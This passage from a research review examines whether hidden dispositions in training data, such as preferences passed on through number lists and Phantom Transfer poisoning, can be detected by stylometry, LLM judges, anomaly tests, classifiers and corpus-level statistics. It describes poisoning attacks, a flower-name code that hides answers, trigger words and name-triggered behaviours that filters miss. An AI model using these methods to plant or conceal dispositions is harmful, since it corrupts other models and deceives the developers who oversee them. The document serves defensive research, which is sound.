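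Three of the detecting models mistakenly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that these models' developers trained them on Claude's output. The mistakes matter for hidden dispositions because such training can copy a style without copying the initial weights on which transfer through number lists seems to depend. Conversely, the comparison of base and chat-tuned models suggests that two models with the same base can write very differently after further training.

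A stylistic match is only a rough guide to whether two models have the same base. Draganov and colleagues' results show that an unrelated base does not guarantee safety when the teacher has freedom over what it writes. Yuan and colleagues found that deliberate rewriting can often make classifiers attribute a text to the wrong model, so a match does not prove where the text came from.

### Two rewrites by the same model

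Suppose a dataset contains 8,000 human documents, 1,000 rewrites by a neutral teacher and 1,000 rewrites by a dolphin-loving copy of the same model. A detector flags 80% of both sets of rewrites and no human documents. If the developer deletes everything it flags, the dolphin-loving teacher's share of the dataset falls from 10% to 2.4%. That may weaken the effect, but it also removes 800 harmless documents, and the dolphin-loving teacher still wrote half of the remaining rewrites.

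The detector reduced the disposition-carrying text only because all of it was machine-written. In a distillation dataset, where a model wrote every document, the same procedure would delete 80% of the data and leave the proportion of disposition-carrying text unchanged.

A more accurate detector would not solve this problem, because the same model wrote both sets of rewrites, as in the owl experiment. Even a perfect editing detector would mark "significantly" as a changed word in the neutral teacher's paraphrase and "dramatically" in the other's. Training also doesn't reward a classifier for telling the two sets apart, because both are labeled "machine".

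## Detection tests on text that carries a disposition

The most direct test is whether a detector can tell disposition-carrying text from matched clean text. Researchers have tried this with human readers, language models, word counts, anomaly tests and trained classifiers. Most attempts failed on single documents, and the few successes relied on thousands of documents from each teacher.

### Readers and prompted language models

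Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in their data by prompting language models to classify the data, reading many examples themselves, and trying in-context learning, which means putting examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. If a model could work out a preference for owls by reading number lists, in-context learning should show it. None of the three methods detected traits reliably. According to Hadley and Gultepe, the in-context test failed even with hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt.

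"Not reliably" doesn't rule out a weak signal. The human check was also informal, since the researchers read the lists themselves. It is good evidence that the lists contain no obvious hints, but it doesn't measure how often a reader could pick the owl teacher's list out of a pair.

The fidelity judges that Gisler and colleagues used on paraphrases can also serve as detectors, but their scores gave almost no clue to which text carried a teacher's animal preference. The first judge rejected 15.2% of the dolphin-loving teacher's animal-free paraphrases and 12.8% of the neutral teacher's. For eagles, the figures were 16.3% and 13.7%. A filter based on this judge would therefore have a true positive rate only two or three percentage points above its false positive rate. Among the accepted paraphrases, the second judge's rejection rate was about the same for every teacher, with or without a favourite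 animal.

### Word and number counts

Gisler and colleagues also counted every word in the accepted paraphrases and listed the words that the animal-loving teachers used more often than the neutral one. The dolphin-loving teacher used "your" 21 times and the neutral teacher used it twice. The eagle-loving teacher used "adventures" 12 times and the neutral teacher never used it.

They ran no significance test because they had picked the words after seeing the counts. A common remedy is to choose the words from one half of the data and count them in the other, keeping all paraphrases of a source sentence in the same half.

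The lists for the two animals overlap, which suggests another problem:

| Word | Neutral teacher → dolphin-loving teacher | Neutral teacher → eagle-loving teacher |
|---|---|---|
| decide | 2 → 12 | 1 → 29 |
| enjoy | 1 → 8 | 0 → 9 |
| harmony | 1 → 6 | 0 → 10 |
| dedicate | 1 → 8 | 1 → 6 |

It is not obvious why a preference for dolphins and a preference for eagles would favour the same words. Perhaps any prompt about love makes the wording warmer, and the neutral teacher had no system prompt. Or the neutral paraphrases may have contained unusually few of these words by chance. If the first explanation is right, a classifier trained on these sets could learn to recognise text written under an affectionate prompt without learning anything about dolphins or eagles.

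van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier on number lists in September 2026. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature of a text a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Its task was to separate lists by teachers with a preference from control lists, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The raw counts support the same conclusion. Qwen's supposedly random numbers peaked at values with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, but the peaks were nearly the same for a panda-loving teacher and the control. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that the peaks come from the task and that no particular number carries the preference. A score of 0.53 rules out filtering list by list, but there could still be a slight tilt across many numbers that adds up over a large dataset.

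### Counts over thousands of answers

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found tilts of this kind. They gave Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B system prompts with 16 traits: eight preferences for rare animals and eight emotions, such as anger. These teacher models then continued lists in six wordless formats, including three-digit numbers, punctuation and DNA-like strings. The control was the same model with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

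Each feature they counted was a character in a particular position, such as an 8 as the second digit of a number. They searched half of the teacher's output for features it overused and checked those features on the other half, with 12,288 answers in each half. They ignored any difference smaller than a noise threshold, which they set by comparing text from neutral prompts. They needed the threshold because even two neutral prompts gave text that differed in 8 to 40 features.

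At least one feature passed in 84 of 96 combinations of trait and format for Qwen, and in 47 of 96 for Llama. No feature passed in any of the 24 runs with neutral prompts. These results are the clearest evidence so far that simple counts can separate a prompted teacher from its neutral copy.

Some differences had an intuitive connection to the preferred animal. Across 28 animals, teachers that preferred large, fast animals tended to write larger numbers. Compared with the neutral teacher, the share of numbers that were 700 or more was 6.6 percentage points higher for the teacher that preferred lions and 1.1 points lower for the one that preferred mice. The neutral teacher also writes many large numbers, so the difference becomes clear only in a large sample. Classifying single numbers by whether they are 700 or more would give an AUROC of only about 0.53 for the lion teacher.

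Kim and Choi also used character counts to tell apart eight teachers that each loved a different animal. They imposed identical restrictions on the teachers, split each one's output in half, and compared the halves. In 45 of 48 comparisons, a half was most similar to the other half by the same teacher, compared with 6 expected by chance. This form of authorship attribution worked on copies of one model that differed only in their prompts. But it required thousands of answers to the same requests from every candidate, which a developer with a dataset of unknown origin wouldn't have.

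The method also failed on teachers that had acquired their trait through fine-tuning. None of the 144 combinations showed a feature above the threshold, and their largest differences from the control were no bigger than those of teachers fine-tuned without a trait. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuned teachers, too, can pass on preferences. This failure matters for accidental transfer because a model with an unnoticed fault is more likely to have acquired it in training than from a prompt.

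A visible difference is also a poor predictor of what a student will learn. Kim and Choi took answers from a raven-loving teacher and a snail-loving teacher and resampled them until the average first digit was the same. This removed the difference in the size of the numbers but did not detectably weaken the transfer of the two preferences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports the reverse case, in which its language-model-based method identified the teacher's trait even from datasets that failed to pass it on.

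### Word filters and LLM judges on Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues ran the broadest set of detection tests on prose. They tested filters on short answers by a Gemma teacher that favoured Catholicism, Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, using only answers that had already passed one round of detection. In that round, about 100 keyword patterns per target removed direct and indirect references. GPT-5.1-mini then rated each remaining answer three times for any sign of favouring the target, and a single rating above zero was enough to discard the answer.

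The first detector was a word filter. For each word w, it compares the word's share of the suspect dataset with its share of a reference dataset of N words:

ratio(w) = f(w, suspect) / [f(w, reference) + 1/N]

The extra 1/N prevents division by zero when the reference doesn't contain the word. The filter removes every document that contains a word whose ratio is above a threshold. The basic version used the ordinary Alpaca dataset as the reference, and its threshold was meant to flag at most 5% of documents in another public dataset, Dolly. The stronger version used matched clean text from the same teacher as the reference.

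The second detector was an LLM judge, again GPT-5.1-mini. In the basic version, it read up to 1,000 examples, described any suspicious themes and checked each document for them. In the stronger version, the researchers told it the target, how they had made the data and what kinds of hints to look for. The table shows the percentage of documents each detector flagged.

| Text | Word filter, ordinary reference | Word filter, matched reference | LLM judge, told nothing | LLM judge, told everything |
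|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Catholicism | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Favours Reagan | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Favours Stalin | 4.2 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Favours the UK | 5.1 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Matched clean text | 3.6 | – | 7.8 | – |

The basic word filter flagged nearly as much clean text as disposition-carrying text, and the basic judge flagged more clean text than disposition-carrying text. Many of the documents the word filter removed contained computer code. The judge that was told nothing looked for conventional signs of trouble. In the Catholicism set, it flagged a random password, a request for credit card digits and a headline about an actor's death.

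The fully informed judge found more relevant documents. In the Catholicism set, it flagged "choir", given as a rhyme for "spire". In the UK set, it flagged "Tea. Rain.", given as two examples of a liquid, and the equation y = mx + c, which Americans usually write with a b instead of a c. These documents plausibly leaked meaning, but there were few of them, and removing them did little to stop the transfer.

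The same kinds of filter worked well on other data. Both basic filters caught every document in which an attacker had inserted the trigger word "BadMagick", with false positive rates of 0% for the word filter and 6% for the judge. On a dataset that gives a model the persona of Hitler, the stronger versions of both filters caught every bad document and flagged almost no good ones. On a dataset that used Israeli dishes to plant a behaviour, the informed judge again caught every bad document, but the word filter caught none.

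Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt an attack that hides the answers to multiple-choice questions in flower names. "Gloriosa", for instance, means answer A. A GPT-5 judge with the code in its instructions removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. So LLM judges can find innocent-looking text if someone can tell them the pattern, but nobody, including the people who made Phantom Transfer, knows the pattern it uses.

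The word filter's failure is only limited evidence about stylometry. Suppose that in 100,000 words, a teacher with a disposition uses a common word 240 times and its neutral copy uses it 200 times, a ratio of only 1.2. If the teacher uses a rare word six times and the neutral copy uses it once, the ratio is 6. The filter therefore responds to rare words, whereas Burrows's Delta and similar methods rely on small shifts in common ones.

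### Embeddings and a trained classifier

Draganov and colleagues next converted each request and answer into an embedding and applied four anomaly tests:

- Activation Clustering sorts the embeddings into groups and looks for a suspicious group.
- Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and removes the documents that lie furthest along it.
- SPECTRE does something similar after rescaling the embeddings, using an estimate of normal variation that outliers can't easily distort.
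- Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags documents that need few splits to separate from the rest.

They judged these tests by what students learned from the documents that remained. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on those documents. The last column gives the results for a classifier described below.

| Target | Random removal of 10% | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation Forest | Five-class classifier |
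|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| UK | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

Each percentage comes from 50 questions, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. None of the four anomaly tests prevented the transfer.

However, the tests had two disadvantages. Anomaly tests look for a minority that differs from the rest, but every document in these datasets came from the teacher with the disposition, so there was no clean majority. The tests also used embeddings from a general-purpose model, which mainly capture meaning. Agarwal and colleagues found that such embeddings do badly at matching texts by the same author on different topics. A fairer test would use an embedding trained on style and a dataset that is mostly clean.

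Hadley and Gultepe tried something similar with number lists. They averaged the internal activity of the model that wrote the lists, separately for 512 lists from a teacher with a steering vector and 512 control lists. The difference between the two averages did not reveal the animal.

The five-class classifier had much more information, because Draganov and colleagues trained it on labelled examples from the same datasets. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model to sort documents into clean text and text favouring each of the four targets. The main text reports roughly 30% accuracy, while the appendix reports 40% on held-out documents, with 12,000 examples per class. Guessing would give 20%. The classifier recognised the Stalin text best, with an F1 score of 0.60, and the Catholicism text worst, with 0.26.

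They then removed every document that the classifier did not label as clean. This stopped the transfer of admiration for Stalin and probably weakened the preference for Catholicism, but it did not affect the preference for the United Kingdom, even though only 4,266 documents remained in that set.

The classifier's accuracy shows that the datasets differ in ways a model can learn, even though the same teacher wrote them all. It doesn't show that the difference is stylistic, because the classifier could also use leaked meaning. A real developer would also need labelled examples for the right target, and anyone who had those would already know which disposition to look for in the trained model.

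### Removing the signal without finding it

If nobody can identify the documents that carry a trait, a developer could try to change all of them. The simplest way is to ban the words or symbols that seem to carry the trait. Kim and Choi did this while their teacher models were writing. In 102 of the 131 combinations that had an overused feature, banning it led to the overuse of another. For example, when a teacher with a preference for slugs could no longer write 8 as the second digit, it began to overuse 3 as the third.

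Harsher bans made the trait more visible. When Kim and Choi banned all digits, a snail-loving teacher model wrote "Snail" in place of numbers. When they banned the animal's name as well, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the name's first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

The bans reduced what students learned. Banning four features left 64% of the transfer, and banning 14 left 26%, although the two teachers' character frequencies still differed by 81% of the original amount. Only someone who controls the teacher can impose these bans. A developer who receives a finished dataset can delete or replace characters, which is a different treatment.

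Removing a name from the training targets doesn't reliably remove a preference for it either. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) left a commercial name out of what the student learned to predict. The student's probability of producing such a name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times the starting value, because tokens that the model represents similarly carried the preference. Madl also found no validated way to predict transfer before training in any of the study's naturally occurring cases.

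Paraphrasing is more thorough because it replaces wording throughout the dataset. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer by the Gemma teacher. The table compares paraphrasing with the word filters and judges. Each figure is the share of answers that named the target, averaged over four student models and four targets.

| Treatment of the training data | Answers naming the target |
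|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 55.7% |
| Word filter, ordinary reference | 51.6% |
| Word filter, matched reference | 52.8% |
| LLM judge, told nothing | 53.3% |
| LLM judge, told everything | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer | 35.9% |
| Matched clean text instead | 0.25% |

Paraphrasing worked best, but it removed only about a third of the effect, and results varied widely. After training on the paraphrased data, GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan in 24% of answers, down from 78%, but named the United Kingdom in 52%, up from 36%. Neither paraphrasing nor the informed judge stopped a version of the attack in which half the dataset was clean and the preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when a request mentioned Reagan.

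The answers were so short that a paraphrase often had little to change. "Charlotte Bronte" became "By Charlotte Bronte", and "Fireworks are exploding" became "Fireworks are going off". In the list of things people forget for a party, "bin liners" became "trash bags". The change removed the British expression but kept the teacher's choice of item. If part of the disposition lies in such choices, a faithful paraphrase can't remove that part.

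Paraphrasing might work better on the dolphin sentences. The teacher controlled only their wording, so a rewrite by an unrelated model should replace most of what the teacher contributed. Gisler and colleagues didn't try this. A paraphraser with a hidden disposition of its own could add it to the whole dataset.

### Tests that are still missing

No published study seems to have tested disposition-carrying text with the full set of features an authorship study would combine: function words, letter sequences, punctuation and sentence structure. The existing tests counted single words, numbers or characters. The 14 measurements that Shan and colleagues used on ordinary machine text would be easy to apply, since each needs only the passage itself, and the matched sets already exist. Kim and Choi's results suggest that such a study should include teachers that acquired their disposition through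 fine-tuning, and several neutral prompts to show how much any change of prompt affects style.

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test with human readers either, let alone trained linguists. Draganov and colleagues say their examples looked harmless to them, but they didn't formally test whether reviewers could find patterns that the filters missed. A simple test would show a linguist some labelled examples, then 100 pairs of paraphrases, one from each teacher, and ask which teacher wrote which. Someone guessing would get 60 or more pairs right only about 3% of the time.

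Longer documents could give a different result. Gisler and colleagues used single sentences, and most of Draganov and colleagues' documents were a few words or a short list. These are far shorter than the 2,000 words that Eder found sufficient for many novels. A teacher that rewrites a whole article makes thousands of choices, which gives stylometry more to measure, but nobody has checked whether the disposition shifts those choices consistently.

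These studies did not test web text, which is the hardest case. They compared texts from teachers that had answered the same requests or paraphrased the same sentences, so topic and genre were nearly identical. On the web, differences between authors, subjects and periods would be much larger than the shifts measured here, so a detector that works on matched texts could still fail.

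## Pooling weak evidence across a whole corpus

The classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained on number lists has an AUROC of 0.53, so it is useless as a filter, but it could still help to show that a whole collection is unusual. Averaging over many documents cancels most of the random variation between them but leaves a small, consistent difference. Similarly, one toss of a coin that lands heads 53% of the time reveals almost nothing about the coin, but 10,000 tosses give about 5,300 heads. That is six standard errors (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) above the 5,000 expected from a fair coin.

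### How many documents an average needs

Suppose the scores of clean documents follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of disposition-carrying documents follow the same curve shifted up by d. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.53 corresponds to a shift of about 0.106 standard deviations. As a filter set to flag 5% of clean documents, this detector would catch 6.2% of the bad ones.

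The average of n scores has a standard error of 1/√n. If a share α of the documents carry the disposition, and the analyst knows the clean distribution exactly, the average should lie

z = αd√n

standard errors above the clean mean. A common threshold for strong evidence is z = 5, which chance alone exceeds about once in 3.5 million tries. Reaching it takes n = (5/αd)² documents:

| Share of documents affected | Documents for a five-sigma result |
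|---|---|
| 100% | 2,200 |
| 10% | 220,000 |
| 1% | 22 million |
| 0.1% | 2.2 billion |

If the affected share of the text is ten times smaller, detecting the tilt takes a sample a hundred times larger, because the tilt shrinks in proportion to that share while random error falls only with the square root of the sample size.

In practice, analysts need more documents than this. If they estimate the clean distribution from an equally large clean sample, that estimate has sampling error too, and the first row becomes 4,400 documents from each side. The formula also assumes that the documents are independent, but the 10,000 paraphrases in the dolphin experiment came from at most 1,000 sentences. If each sentence had ten paraphrases whose scores correlated at 0.3, the whole set would carry only as much information as about 2,700 independent documents.

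The AUROC of 0.53 may be noise. When two sets of m documents do not differ, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 1/√(6m). With 100 lists from each teacher, the standard error is 0.041, so 0.53 would be less than one standard error from guessing. With 2,000 from each, it is 0.009, and 0.53 would be more than three standard errors from guessing. Van der Weijden and colleagues don't report how many lists they used to test the classifier. If the true AUROC is 0.51, the number of documents needed in the first row of the table rises from 2,200 to about 20,000. If it is 0.5, no number of documents is enough.

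### Two-sample tests

Statisticians call the general problem two-sample testing: given two collections, decide whether they come from the same distribution. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) credits Friedman with the idea of using a classifier for this. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Label the documents from one collection 0 and those from the other 1.
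2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how often chance alone would give an accuracy that high.

If the collections don't differ, the accuracy on n test documents approximately follows a bell curve with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 10,000 test documents, the standard error is half a percentage point. If a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two collections, an AUROC of 0.53 means it can classify at most about 52.1% of documents correctly, which is more than four standard errors above chance on a test set of this size.

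Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the test's power, which is its chance of noticing a real difference. For a classifier with accuracy 1/2 + ε and a 5% false positive rate, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²) ).

At 52.1% accuracy this gives about 60% with 2,000 test documents and over 99% with 10,000.

The five-class classifier that Draganov and colleagues trained on Phantom Transfer looks much better by this standard than it did as a filter. On 1,000 independent test documents, 30% accuracy would be about eight standard errors above the 20% expected from guessing.

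*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out two weaknesses of these tests. The documents used for training can't also count as evidence, and accuracy is a crude statistic because it counts a document classified correctly with 51% confidence as much as one classified correctly with 99% confidence. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead, which approximates a likelihood-ratio test. For the shift of 0.106, averaging the scores would take about 8,800 test documents to reach five sigma, while accuracy would take about 13,900.

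Kernel tests don't train a classifier. The analyst chooses a function k that measures the similarity of two documents, then compares similarities within and between the collections. The best-known statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from one collection, and y and y′ from the other. If documents have an average similarity of 0.40 within the first collection, 0.42 within the second and 0.39 between them, the result is 0.04. To judge whether 0.04 is large, the analyst can shuffle the documents between the collections many times and recalculate the result each time. The choice of k determines what the test can detect. A similarity based on meaning picks up changes of subject, while one based on function words is more sensitive to style.

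Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared both approaches on papers from a machine learning conference. Their neural-network classifier distinguished pairs of fields, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience, in essentially every trial, using test sets of 138 to 394 papers. The full kernel test detected these differences in 88–100% of trials, and a faster approximation did so in 24–97%. When both samples came from the same field, the classifier falsely detected a difference in 0.2% of trials. These results show that the tests work on text, and that they can detect a difference in topic from a few hundred documents.

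### Estimating the share of machine text

A two-sample test can show that a collection has changed, but not how much of it has. Mixture estimation, which *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* applied to peer reviews, estimates what share is machine-written. In a hypothetical example that uses only one word, "commendable" appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 11% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 2% of a new collection's sentences, about 10% of all its sentences are machine-written, since (2 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.1.

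The real method uses every non-technical adjective. The researchers took reviews from before ChatGPT as the human sample and had a language model review papers to produce the machine sample. For each adjective t they calculated p(t), the share of human sentences that contain it. The probability of a sentence x under the human distribution is then

P(x) = ∏ p(t) × ∏ (1 − p(t)),

where the first product covers the adjectives in the sentence and the second covers all the others. They calculated Q(x) in the same way from the machine sample, and chose the α that maximises

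Σ log[ (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x) ].

They validated the method on mixtures of human and machine reviews in known proportions, with a machine share between 0% and 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for two conferences and within 2.4 points for a third. The best method that classified texts one at a time had errors of up to 6.2 points on familiar reviews and 11.2 points on less familiar ones. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that counting the reviews that DetectGPT or RADAR flagged gave almost the same estimate whatever the true share was.

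On real reviews, the method gave these estimates of the share of sentences that a model had substantially modified:

| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

The estimate barely rose when ChatGPT corrected only typos and grammar, so the later figures probably reflect heavier use. The true share before ChatGPT should be close to zero, so the first column shows an error of about two points. That error is small compared with the rise at ICLR, but it would hide a disposition present in 1% of a dataset.

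To apply the method to hidden dispositions, an analyst would use matched clean text for P and disposition-carrying text for Q. These are much more alike than human and machine writing. With a shift of 0.106, the estimated share would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points on 10,000 documents, and reducing that to one point would take around 880,000 documents. The analyst would also need a sample of Q, and therefore some idea of which disposition to look for. The choice of sample affects the estimate even for ordinary machine text. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, note that two such studies estimated the machine share of the same computer science abstracts at 18% and 35%, and attribute the gap to the choice of prompts and models.

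### Excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided the need for a machine sample. They borrowed the idea of excess mortality, which compares deaths in a crisis with the number expected from earlier years. Their data were 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they projected the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it if earlier trends had continued:

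expected 2024 share = 2022 share + 2 × (rise from 2021 to 2022, or 0 if it fell)

The excess is the observed share minus the expected share. For "potential" it was 5.2 percentage points, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. If language models caused the whole excess for "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts.

Combining words raises this lower bound. A set of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

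The researchers also ran the method on earlier years to measure ordinary change. From 2013 to 2019, no word had an excess above one point. The pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021, almost all related to subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, almost all related to style. This contrast makes language models a convincing explanation, but the researchers drew that explanation from their knowledge of the period and their reading of the word list. The calculation can't identify the cause of a change.

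Holzwarth and colleagues turned the lower bound into an estimate of the share itself. If h is the expected share of documents with a marker word and f the observed share, then at least

(f − h) / (1 − h)

of the documents had machine assistance. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33%, so the bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. With a large enough set of marker words, nearly every machine-assisted paper contains at least one, and the bound comes close to the true share. The result was 89% for full papers in that month. In simulations with known shares, the method was always within two points of the truth, provided the expected frequencies were right.

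That condition is hard to meet. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) analysed 398,296 abstracts and ran placebo tests on years before ChatGPT, when the excess should be zero. Single words still showed an excess of 0.1 to 2.2 points, and sets of words showed up to 2.9. Before Lee corrected for changes in the mix of journals and in the headings inside abstracts, some words in one of these years seemed 30 times too common.

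The Korean estimates for 2026 also depend heavily on the method. A set of marker words gave a lower bound of 33.0%, of which 14.7 points remained when Lee kept only words that three language models all classified as style. Holzwarth and colleagues' method gave 72.1%. All three figures are far above the placebo results, so the shift is real, but its size is uncertain. (Lee cites an objection by Topaz and Bahl that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many people use language models.)

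The signs of a hidden disposition are much fainter. The eagle-loving teacher used its most overused word, "decide", only 28 more times than the neutral teacher did. Even if every use was in a different one of the 10,000 paraphrases, the share containing the word would differ by less than 0.3 percentage points. In text collected over several years, a difference that small would be within the range Lee found when there was no effect to detect.

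### Why a significant difference is not enough

All these methods detect differences in wording, and many harmless changes alter wording. In Kim and Choi's experiments, switching between two neutral prompts was enough to alter it. Model updates have a similar effect. Lee found that the marker words in Korean abstracts changed between 2025 and 2026 as new generations of models appeared.

Even a difference in sampling temperature can cause a highly significant result when no disposition is involved. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely words. Suppose a model at temperature 1 uses "significantly" 60% of the time and "dramatically" 40%. At temperature 0.8, the share of "significantly" rises to 62.4%. Over 10,000 such choices, that is a difference of nearly five standard errors.

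Knowing which features changed may not help either. Long and Paulo found that the numbers most useful for instilling a preference varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds. An excess of "087" therefore doesn't indicate what a given student will learn.

Adding documents does not solve the problem, because it reduces only random error. Suppose the average scores of harmless collections vary with a standard deviation of τ, on the same scale as the shift d. For a collection in which every document is affected, the evidence is then

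z = d / √(τ² + 1/n).

If τ is 0.05, the 2,200 documents that seemed to give a five-sigma result give only about two sigma, and an unlimited number would give 2.1. If only 1% of documents are affected, the average shifts by 0.001, a fiftieth of τ, and no amount of text would reveal it. The value 0.05 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured τ for hidden dispositions. Measuring it would take many clean collections, because each one provides a single value.

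### When a matched reference exists

The only way to make τ small is to compare the corpus with reference text produced in the same way. Ideally, the reference comes from the same version of the same model, responding to the same requests at the same temperature, with the same filtering. For a rewritten dataset, it also has to start from the same source documents. Generating the reference with several neutral system prompts would be better than using one.

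Experimenters have such a reference by design. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, use the disposition-carrying and clean versions of Phantom Transfer as a controlled testbed. Outside experiments, the best available reference depends on where the text came from:

| Situation | Best available reference | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own model writes the data under a special system prompt | The same model and requests with neutral prompts | Neutral prompts also differ from each other |
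| The model acquired a fault during training | An earlier checkpoint | It lacks everything else the model has learned since |
| Someone selected documents from a public dataset | The full dataset | Selecting for quality also changes the mix |
| A supplier delivers data in batches | Earlier batches | They may carry the same disposition |
| The origin of the data is unknown | Older or similar text | Topics, authors and models all differ |

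The first case is the easiest, but a developer who controls the system prompt can read it directly. In the second case, which covers most accidental transfer, running the faulty model again only reproduces the fault. An outside buyer could recreate a dataset if the seller named the model and published the prompts and settings, but a malicious seller could leave out the prompt that mattered.

Pooling may be most practical for comparing batches from one supplier. If the model, requests and settings are supposed to stay the same, an unexplained change in style is a reason to ask the supplier what happened, even though it is poor evidence of a disposition.

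### Clean data can activate a disposition

Even a perfect comparison of one source with its reference can miss the effects of mixing sources. Text that seems harmless when a model trains on it alone can give the model a disposition once clean data is added. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) calls this homeopathic learning. The coding experiment in section 1, where clean examples made a model's misbehaviour worse, is one case.

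Their clearest example uses number lists. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists for a user called Michael. The clean lists came from the same model without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. No list contained any German. They then fine-tuned students and asked them ordinary questions:

| Training data | German answers when the user is Michael |
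|---|---|
| 5,000 Michael lists | 0% |
| The same lists, with as many training steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 Michael lists | at most 4% |
| 5,000 Michael lists and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The student trained on the mixture never answered in German when the user had another name. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were Michael lists and disappeared when all or none were. About 500 Michael lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough for the student to start learning the behaviour.

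Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of assigning credit. When every training example is a number list for Michael, the student can link the German tendency to number lists or to Michael. Linking it to number lists takes a smaller change in the model, and the tendency then doesn't appear in conversation. Clean lists for other users rule that link out, which leaves the name. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears in conversation with Michael is

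L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)],

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated ones leave it at 0.03.

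The experiments mostly support this account. Removing the names eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested, and so did replacing the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca. The effect doesn't require a teacher. Students trained on 600 outdated bird names given to Michael adopted a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of answers to that name. Adding 20,000 current bird names given to other users raised this to over 70%.

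However, clean data is not always necessary. A Gemma student learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more Michael lists alone, a result the regression model does not explain. In earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, subliminal learning nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. The language models in Clarke and colleagues' study were small, and nearly all used LoRA. Nobody has tested the effect in pretraining.

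Developers therefore can't safely approve each source separately. Someone who trained one test model on the Michael lists and another on the clean lists would find nothing wrong with either source. The same could happen without an attacker when a developer distils several specialist models into one. If the coding teacher has a fault and the others don't, the student may show it only when writing code. The developer would have to train a model on the final mixture and test that model with prompts typical of each source.

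The developer can mix a source with other data without changing the word and number frequencies within it, so stylometric comparisons have a different weakness here. The clean lists provide the matched reference that is usually missing, since they come from the same model and the same kind of request. If the German instruction shifted scores by 0.106 standard deviations, comparing the 5,000 Michael lists with the 100,000 others would give a difference of about seven standard errors. But nobody has measured the actual shift, and the analyst would have to think of dividing the data by user name. Searching 10,000 divisions would raise the threshold for a significant result to about 4.4 standard errors, and in ordinary data many divisions would exceed it for harmless reasons.

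Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing datasets. This would take away the trigger without anyone having to find the affected text, but they haven't tested it.

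## Cost and false alarms at pretraining scale

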